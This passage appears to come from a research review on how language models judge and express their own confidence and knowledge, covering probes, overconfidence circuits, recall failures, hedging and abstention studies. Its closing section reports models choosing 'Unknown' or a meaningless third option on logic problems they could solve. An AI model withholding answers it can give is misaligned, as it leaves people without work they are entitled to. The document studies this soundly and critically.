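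- **Swapping.** Replacing the line break's hidden state with one from a low-confidence question lowered the rating, although the question and answer on the page were unchanged. A swap between two high-confidence questions had much less effect.
- **Blocking.** Preventing the last token from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Preventing it from reading the line break changed about 21%.

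The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer as it finishes writing it, store the result next to the answer and retrieve it later. But the blocking left most ratings unchanged, and with a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, so the information must also travel by other routes. Kumaran and colleagues call storage the dominant route.

They also describe the stored signal as richer than token probability, because it accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together accounted for 10%. Stated confidence was still slightly worse than the answer's average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

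### Two directions that hardly overlap

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked why a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy. They studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of correct answers in 50 attempts at each question, then trained a linear probe to predict that share from the model's hidden state before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured accuracy. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its confidence, without solving the problem.

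Both probes worked, but the cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.04 in every layer, about what two random directions would give in a space with several thousand dimensions. A change along the accuracy direction would therefore leave the confidence probe's reading almost unchanged. Comparing only two directions can miss a broader overlap, so Miao and Ungar also removed ten accuracy directions at once from the hidden states. The hidden states still predicted stated confidence 96 to 99% as well as before.

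When Miao and Ungar compared directions found by subtracting averages, the overlap was larger, with a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model gave only a rating and as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They conclude that reasoning about a problem contaminates the model's confidence. Their set-up doesn't support this well. The joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the hidden state before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the difference, though the request for a solution may have.

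They then used the accuracy probe's estimate for each question as a target and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. The hidden states therefore contain usable information about accuracy, and stated confidence can be moved to match it. This isn't evidence that the model had already judged its accuracy and failed to report it, because the probe had to learn from thousands of marked attempts which numbers in the hidden states to read. Instead of steering the model, a developer could show users the probe's estimate.

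### The components that raise confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers copied the conversation and replaced the wrong answer with the correct one. They measured how strongly the model leaned towards high confidence by subtracting its average score for numbers from 0 to 30 from its average score for numbers from 70 to 99.

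They kept the cases where the swap sharply lowered this measure, since these should contain the clearest push towards unjustified confidence. They then estimated how much of the change each connection between components carried. Most of the effect came from a small set of MLP blocks and attention heads in the middle and late layers, and the set was much the same for all three collections of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 1% of the total, removed 74 to 79% of the bias towards high confidence.

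Finally, they steered the top ten components away from high confidence and tested the models on all the questions, including those answered correctly. The table shows the steering strength that gave the lowest calibration error.

| Model | Questions | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA (facts about people and things) | 0.49 → 0.11 | 0.43 → 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen (Google searches) | 0.55 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.16 |
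| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.31 → 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.57 → 0.02 | 0.50 → 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 0.51 → 0.09 | 0.45 → 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.27 → 0.24 |

In a check on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error on PopQA fell from 0.65 to 0.07.

Much of this improvement probably comes from lowering confidence overall. Qwen got 62.5% of the MMLU questions right, so stating 62.5% confidence every time would have given it a Brier score of 0.23, which is better than its score after steering. On NQOpen, where it got about 21% right, stating 21% every time would have scored about the same as steering. A standard statistical correction of the stated numbers also reduced Llama's error on PopQA to 0.01, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about causes than as a remedy.

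A control experiment suggests a different role for the circuit. Its components respond to whether an answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is true. For example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician. The researchers replaced this answer with "politician", "political leader", "priest" or "board game". Across many such questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered the leaning towards high confidence by about the same amount.

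That result applies to the cases the researchers selected. In other cases, inserting the truth *raised* confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. So the truth of an answer sometimes does affect stated confidence, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain how the rest of the system works. They also found that moderate steering worked better than strong steering, perhaps because the same components carry some useful information. Because they tested only post-trained models, they can't say whether post-training created the circuit, although reward training is a plausible cause.

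### How the accounts fit together

Cacioli reads the studies by Kumaran and colleagues, Miao and Ungar, and Zhao and colleagues as describing one fault, in which the model has the information but doesn't report it. The studies partly agree. The components Zhao and colleagues identified act at the last token before the rating, mostly in later layers, where Kumaran and colleagues also found the stored signal being read out. A model could store a moderately informative evaluation of its answer and then raise the rating as it writes it. Zhao and colleagues also found little overlap between their circuit and the one that retrieves facts, much as Miao and Ungar found little overlap between the directions they identified.

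Training can apparently improve the last step. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training in Llama-3-8B moved doubtful wrong answers from high stated confidence to low, without simply lowering confidence everywhere. The training mainly changed how the late layers turn hidden states into a rating.

But the studies measured different things. Miao and Ungar's models rated their chance of solving a problem they had not yet attempted, so there was no answer to store an evaluation next to. The other two teams asked about an answer already given. Nobody has yet traced the whole path from recognising a name to storing an evaluation and writing a number in a single model. The early and late steps may be only loosely connected. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and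 strengthening its recognition features changed this only slightly.

### From small models to the largest

The storage account has the strongest evidence of applying more widely. Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, however, confidence information was also spread through the written reasoning, and disrupting the line break alone had no clear effect. The leading models reason at much greater length, so a single storage location may matter less in them. Nguyen and colleagues' method for predicting when to abstain also worked on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

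The specific circuits and directions are less likely to generalize to other models. Zhao and colleagues found circuits made up mostly of MLP blocks in Qwen and of a more mixed set of components in Llama, though the two models are about the same size. Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in the 9B version of Gemma 2 than in the 2B version. Training may matter more than size. Kazei found a much stronger signal of correctness in Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3-1.7B, and the gap was almost as large with Qwen3-4B. Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions it tended to answer wrongly, and the published accounts of the other models describe no such step.

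The newest large models often state confidence that is closer to their accuracy. Their stated numbers may follow the internal signal more closely, or they may be less biased towards high numbers, or both. Outsiders can't tell which, because these experiments require access to hidden states. Of these studies, only Anthropic's was on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

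## Facts a model has stored but does not produce

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the right one stored. Li and colleagues call this a failure of self-expression in their survey. It needs a different remedy from ignorance, since a larger model or more training text can supply a missing fact but may do little to help a model produce one it has already stored.

Researchers have used three methods to test whether a model that gives a wrong answer has stored the right one. They have trained a probe to rank possible answers, shown the model the passage where it probably encountered the fact in training, and given it the first token of the right answer.

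### Answers that a probe ranks first

Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's knowledge by taking pairs of one right and one wrong answer and finding the share that are ranked correctly. They say that a model has *hidden knowledge* if this share is higher when answers are ranked using its hidden states than when they are ranked using its output probabilities. They tried three ways of scoring answers from the output: the probability of the whole answer, that probability corrected for length, and the true-or-false method of Kadavath and colleagues. To score answers from the hidden states, they used a linear probe.

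One question in the study was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but Google's Gemma 2 9B usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how three of the scores rank the right answer and four wrong ones.

| Candidate | Probability of the answer | "Is this true?" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
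| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Knowledge score | 0/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

The answer's probability ranks Volvo Buses last, so it gets none of the four pairs right. The true-or-false score gets three right, because it ties Volvo Buses with BMW Group and a tie doesn't count. The probe gets all four right, even though it gives Volvo Buses less than an even chance of being correct, because the measure depends only on the order. Its knowledge score is therefore a third higher than the best output score.

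The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, whose answers are hard to guess. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question from each of three small models, had another model mark them, and added the right answer by hand if it had not appeared. The probe beat every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its knowledge score was 40% higher than the best output score, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

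For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. In about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one. A stricter count, which also requires the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%, lowers the figure to 7.2% of all questions.

Such knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the right answer was not always among them. When the researchers made sure it was, the probe scored it highest 32.0% of the time.

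### Whether the probe reads knowledge or adds it

The probe can't have learned from its training that Volvo Buses makes the B58, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and filtered out overlaps with the test. They used questions that the model could answer and paired its right answer to each with a wrong one, so the probe had to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that hidden states also contain "public" features of a question, such as its topic, which any model would represent. Those features could help a probe predict which questions a model will get right, but they can't explain how the probe ranks several answers to the same question.

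A more serious objection is that much of what probes find may already be visible in the output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

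The model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well. The difference between them tended to be larger for valid conclusions, giving an AUROC of 0.89, but it favoured "yes" even for invalid ones. When the researchers required a larger difference before counting a reply as "yes", accuracy rose from 50% to 81% without using hidden states. In the 8B version, the probe added almost nothing, with an AUROC of 0.99 compared with 0.98 for the output.

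This could explain some reports of hidden knowledge. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes identified the right option more often than the models chose it. A simple bias, such as a tendency to pick the first option, could produce that result. Gekhman and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because moving a cut-off doesn't change the order of the answers. Their true-or-false score, the same kind that Villuri and colleagues used, was the best output score in every comparison, and it did well enough on Llama to account for the small gap there.

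The probe may also have picked up something other than the fact. The right answers that the researchers added by hand were names of real people and companies, while some of the models' wrong answers may have been invented names. A probe that had learned to prefer real names would rank some right answers first without detecting who married whom. Villuri and colleagues give some reason to worry about such cues, because they found that in ordinary question answering, ten features of an answer's visible text matched or beat probes in their transfer tests. Chance can't explain the 9%, though, because the questions about spouses drew more than 200 different answers each on average, and a random ranking would very rarely put the right one first.

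The hidden states of these small models therefore probably contain facts that their output scores don't reveal. But, as with other probes, this doesn't show that the models can use those facts. Getting the models to produce them would be better evidence.

### Facts that a model can complete but not recall

Calderon and colleagues look only at what a model writes, so their method also works for commercial systems. Their test, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and checked them with web searches. The researchers then checked questions by hand and removed the few faulty ones they found.

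A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks: continuing the Wikipedia passage from just before the key name, or answering a question that replaces the passage's last sentence. The model must do both without thinking first, because thinking might let it work out an answer that it had not stored. To know the fact, it must answer all four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. The researchers asked those four questions with thinking off and again with it on, which gives five profiles:

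| Profile | Stored? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In the last profile, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts, guessed it, or stored it in a way that the two tasks did not detect.

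The researchers tested 13 models. The leading ones, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them. With thinking, they still failed on 11% to 12%. Most of their errors were therefore failures to recall facts they had stored. Recall failures made up a smaller share of errors for GPT-5.2 than for the strongest models, but still more than 70%.

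Larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall a larger share of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion). Over the same range, recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors and reached 40% of all facts when the models answered without thinking.

The definitions of "stored" and "known" exaggerate the gap, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each item, with or without the passage, and the results were independent. It would pass at least one of the two storage tasks 99% of the time, but all four questions only 66% of the time. This difference would look like a large recall problem even though the passage had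 no effect.

Results for the same fact must be strongly correlated, so the real distortion is smaller. GPT-5 still failed on about 17% of its stored facts when the researchers counted only questions in the original direction. A gap remains, but someone who asks a question once, in the original direction, should see a lower rate of recall failure than the headline figure.

All the facts come from Wikipedia, which is an even greater limitation. Developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training, so a model that has stored 98% of these facts may have stored a much smaller share of those in technical manuals or local records. The passages, typically about 100 words long, might also help a model guess a name, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

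### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails more often for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with those from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. An error about an obscure person can therefore look like the result of too little training data, as with facts seen once in training, even when the model has stored the fact. This finding applies to obscure Wikipedia pages, which may still be much better represented in training than most obscure facts.

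Recall also fails more often when a question reverses the order in which the source gives the fact. The extreme case is the *reversal curse*, the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A", which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Reversal Curse*. Their training text described invented celebrities, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). For some celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for others the description always came first. A model trained on this sentence may be able to say what Barrington directed but not who directed the film. Since the people are fictitious, the model can't have seen the reversed fact elsewhere.

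*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, a model that learns "Oasis is a band" shouldn't conclude that any band someone mentions is Oasis. A fair test of reversal therefore asks for something the original fact determines, such as who directed a particular film.

One remedy is to change the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Their models did much better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

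The effect in WikiProfile is milder, perhaps because many of its facts appear in training data in both directions. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source and 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice form, however, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

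Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have stored the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. But a model could pass the multiple-choice test with only the original direction. Given "Oasis" as one of four options for the band that first played at the Boardwalk, it could recall each band's first gig and pick the band that matches. Passing would then show that the model has stored the fact, but not that it has stored a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. On this account, reversed questions without answer options are hard because the model has no list of bands to check.

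### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models a much smaller hint than a Wikipedia passage. They started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. The hint is similar to the first sound of a word, which often helps people produce a word they couldn't recall. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. They left questions with one-token answers out of their main results because the hint would be the whole answer.

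The hint corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors. The three weakest models had the lowest shares, and all the others were between 40% and 50%. The hint also made some right answers wrong, but only about 5% of them in the larger models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer hints combined, so the model often went wrong in how it began the answer.

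The hint gives away part of the answer, which could help a model guess a fact it hasn't stored. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris if told that it starts with P, and a token can reveal more than one letter, up to a whole word. Results in other languages suggest that how much the hint reveals matters. Without a hint, Gemma 3 27B answered 43% of questions correctly in English and 38% in Russian. The hint added 20 percentage points in English but only 7 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

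Controls showed that not just any opening helps. A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a general phrase for introducing an answer made no difference. But these controls don't show whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it with the help of the hint.

A further experiment better tests whether the hint does more than narrow down the possible answers. The researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as one answered by Paris and another by London, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They used only questions where the right token was not among the model's own likely choices, and pairs where the model had given the right and wrong tokens about the same probability. If the hint only narrowed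 down the answers, the model should be equally confident in continuing from either token.

Both hints changed the model's answer on most questions, at similar rates. But in the four models tested, the continuation was more confident after the right hint in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% expected by chance. The models therefore had some information about which hint was right, though the effect is modest. If a model was always more confident after the right hint when it had stored the fact, and equally likely to be more confident after either hint when it hadn't, these figures would mean that it had stored the answers to about 20% to 34% of these questions.

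To compare the hint with reasoning, Sok and colleagues also let each model reason through a question 16 times and checked whether any attempt reached the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, their published figures imply that at least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, but for only about 43% of the errors that it had not. The hint therefore tends to correct errors that the model can also overcome without it.

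The researchers treat a correct answer in any of the 16 attempts as a sign that the fact is stored, and they attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues turn thinking off when they test for storage, because a model can also reach a right answer by inference or a lucky guess. Allowing 16 attempts gives the model many chances to guess correctly.

The method measures recall failures but doesn't fix them, because the hint comes from the answer key. When the researchers instead had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the continuation it scored highest, accuracy improved only slightly. The right answer was among the candidates for two thirds of the questions, but the model usually gave a higher score to the continuation of its own wrong beginning.

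### Thinking as a source of hints

A model that thinks before answering can produce its own hints without access to the correct answer. In WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models designed for thinking had stored but could not recall without it, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. If thinking mainly helped models to guess, these rates should be closer. Thinking also helped most where recall without it was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

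These questions need no calculation or chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this on three models whose thinking can be switched on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted the questions that got at least one right answer. With thinking on, the models gave right answers that they almost never produced without it. Questions that required several steps didn't clearly benefit more than simple ones.

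Part of the benefit of thinking came from having more computation before the answer. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original's length. Accuracy on a corrected set of SimpleQA questions was 20.6% without thinking and 26.2% with this filler, close to the 27.9% reported for real thinking. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. Results got worse with more than about 2,000 tokens of filler.

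The content of the thinking matters too, especially for reaching answers that rarely appear. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model named Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the question with thinking off. The model again named Birendra. Across both sets of questions, these lists of facts helped more than filler of similar length, and over many attempts they recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

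False facts in the model's thinking can mislead it in the same way. On the SimpleQA questions, 41% of answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

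### Training models to recall

Reinforcement learning can make stored facts easier to produce, even when a model answers without reasoning first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions directly, with a reward for correct answers. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising answers during this training. On questions from Google searches, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 35% to 50% for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Across three small models and three sets of questions, the average relative gain was about 27%.

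Most of the gain came from raising the probability of correct answers that the models could already produce. After training, one or two attempts at a question succeeded about as often as 16 or 32 attempts had before. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly matched the trained ones. Training corrected about half of the errors where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier samples, but only 6% to 13% where it had never appeared.

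The most useful training questions were the ones a model had never answered correctly in 128 tries. Training on these alone gave about 83% of the full improvement. A right answer still turned up occasionally during training, and the reward then made it more likely. The improvement carried over to test questions about other facts, so the models seem to have become better at recall in general. They may also have learned what kind of answer these question sets expect, but they improved even when trained on one set and tested on another, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

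Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used a similar reward with thinking on. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its thinking became slightly longer but didn't look consistently better to the researchers. On many of the questions it got right only after training, it simply reached the answer sooner.

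That improvement looks much larger under exact-match marking, rising from 36.5% to 63.6%. This marking accepts only answers identical to a listed one, so the model also gains marks by leaving out extra words. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found the opposite effect after training a model on specialised material. Of 300 trivia answers that the model appeared to have lost, 77% failed because of their format or extra words. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300. Exact-match marking can therefore make a change of style look like a failure of recall.

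Neither form of reinforcement learning helped much on SimpleQA, where the models started at about 3% to 5% accuracy. The models may not have stored the facts, or they may produce the right answers so rarely that training has almost nothing to reward. Both studies rewarded only right answers, which encourages guessing.

### How far the methods agree

The three methods report shares of different things, so their figures can't be compared directly. The probe's 9% is a share of all questions, WikiProfile's figures are shares of facts, and the first-token figures are shares of errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token corrected 46% of errors, or about 17% of all questions. In the 70B version, it corrected a similar share of errors, but this amounts to about 12% of all questions because the model made fewer errors.

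In both WikiProfile and the first-token experiments, larger models still had recall failures. In Gemma 3, these failures made up a larger share of errors as model size increased. Supplying the first token corrected 40% to 50% of errors in nearly every model above the smallest sizes. The probe study's models were too similar in size to test this pattern.

The methods agree less well on how much weak models have stored. According to WikiProfile, Gemma 3 1B had stored at most about 15% of the facts. On the trivia and search questions, it answered about 20% correctly without a hint, and giving it the first token as a hint corrected a third of its errors, which would bring the total to about 46%. Those questions may concern better-known facts, but the difference is large enough to suggest that weak models guessed many of the corrected answers from the hint.

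Reinforcement learning provides a rough check on the probe. The probe ranked the right answer first in about one in six of the questions where 1,000 samples had contained no right answer. Training corrected 6% to 13% of errors where 128 samples had contained no right answer. The two results come from different questions and mostly different models, and training could have improved some guesses, but together they suggest that models store a small share of the answers that never appear in repeated sampling.

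For the leading commercial models, the evidence comes mainly from WikiProfile and from the effects of thinking. It is strong for facts in Wikipedia, which these models have usually stored but often fail to produce directly. It doesn't show how many errors on specialised tests such as AA-Omniscience have the same cause, because the models may not have stored those facts.

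## Correct answers that are hedged, withheld or given up

A model that can produce the right answer may still word it so doubtfully that a reader discounts it, decline to give it, or drop it when someone objects. Like failures of recall, these are failures to express what the model knows, but here the model can easily retrieve the answer.

### Whether the wording matches the model's confidence

Asked about Barack Obama, a model might reply that he is an American politician and add, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, use a reply like this to explain their measure of faithful uncertainty. They give each claim in the reply two scores between 0 and 1:

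- **Decisiveness** is the probability that someone would give the claim after reading only the reply. In practice, another language model estimates it.
- **Confidence** is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim.

The faithfulness of the reply is then

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a reply states flatly that Obama is a politician, and all 20 further answers agree. That claim scores 1 for both decisiveness and agreement, so there is no gap. Suppose the reply also gives the date 1961, but with a hedge that lowers the claim's decisiveness to 0.5, and 18 of the 20 answers agree on the date. The gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the faithfulness of the whole reply is 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. The reply loses points because it hedges a date that the model gives nearly every time. It would also lose points if it stated a date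 flatly and the other answers contradicted it.

The measure ignores whether the answer is right, so a model that gives 1962 every time without hedging gets full marks even if 1962 is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* calls such errors "honest mistakes" and argues that faithful wording is a more attainable goal than accuracy, because the model only has to match its wording to its own confidence.

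Most models are confident most of the time, so they could get a good average by never hedging. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort replies into ten bands of confidence and weight each band equally. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, which they treat as the baseline. A more demanding baseline would be a model that words every answer as an even chance. The gaps between its worded and actual confidence would range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25, so it would score 0.75, although readers could learn nothing from its hedges. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a model hedges in the right places.

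The five GPT and Gemini models in the 2024 study never hedged unless asked to, and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge uncertain answers, Gemini Ultra scored highest, at 0.70. Even then, the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and gave inconsistent answers without hedging.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each set. The researchers then tried longer system prompts, which describe the model as good at sensing how sure it is and give examples of hedging phrases. On questions about people and things, many of them obscure, these prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. Accuracy stayed about the same across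 the wider set of tests.

In the four models the researchers checked, the examples of hedging phrases, without the talk of self-awareness, produced roughly half to three quarters of the gain. None of them scored above 0.75, so a general increase in hedging could account for much of the improvement. At least under the simpler prompts, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated in most models.

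### Hedges in newer models

Training a model to reason can make it sound much less sure while changing its measured confidence much less. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared two small models with versions that developers had trained further on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They scored each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B's steps fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after this training. Its confidence, measured from token probabilities, fell only from 0.91 to 0.82, and a second measure that also uses hidden states rose slightly. Llama 3.1 8B changed in the same way.

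The retrained models wrote more expressions of hesitation and self-correction, probably because DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is full of them. A phrase such as "wait, let me check" may lead the model to check a step, so it does not necessarily indicate doubt. A model that expresses hesitation in its reasoning may also state the final answer without hedging. The finding matters most for people who read the reasoning to judge how far to trust the answer.

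The system prompts from MetaFaith hardly changed the faithfulness of the reasoning models. Their measured faithfulness also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence based on repeated sampling.

Models may use hedges consistently but differently from people. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, people would misread it at first but could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each model and phrase, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences containing that phrase, again by repeated sampling. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's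 confidence when it used the phrase elsewhere.

For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets. Someone who learned how confident GPT-5 is when it writes "probably" on one subject could therefore misread the word on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12. But all its phrases went with nearly the same level of confidence, so the prediction was easy and a reader could learn little from which phrase it used.

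Most models did rank their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to the next. Much of this consistency came from answers with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan counted as a phrase. When they left those answers out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The absence of a hedge therefore seems to have a fairly stable meaning in these models, while the difference between "probably" and "I think" means much less.

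Training may work better than prompts. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answers, added hedges that reflected how much the answers varied, and trained the model on the result. They aimed to change the wording but not the answers, and they report more faithful hedging across several models and sets of questions. Such training examples can go out of date, because the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time, which further training can change. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* points out that if the training text says "I don't know" about a fact the model does know, the model learns a false doubt.

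### Choosing "Unknown" on solvable problems

Small changes to a prompt can make a model withhold its answer altogether. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three of the cheaper commercial models 1,000 logic problems. For each problem, the model had to say whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every problem had a definite answer, with half the conclusions true and half false. The researchers then asked the same questions with "Unknown" as a third option.

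| Model | Problems | Right, two options | Right, with "Unknown" added | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Artificial | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Written by people | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Artificial | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Written by people | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Artificial | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
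| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Written by people | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the meaningless word nearly as often. In one reply, the model described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues removed the third option and asked the models the problems they had declined again, to see whether they could have solved them. The models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the models could answer but chose to abstain. That is true of only some of the problems, because guessing between two options would get 50% right. If the models either solved a problem or guessed, they solved about 32% and guessed the rest. By this rough estimate, about a third of the abstentions were needless,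 which is about 11 of every 100 problems overall. The other two thirds were reasonable, because the models could not solve those problems.

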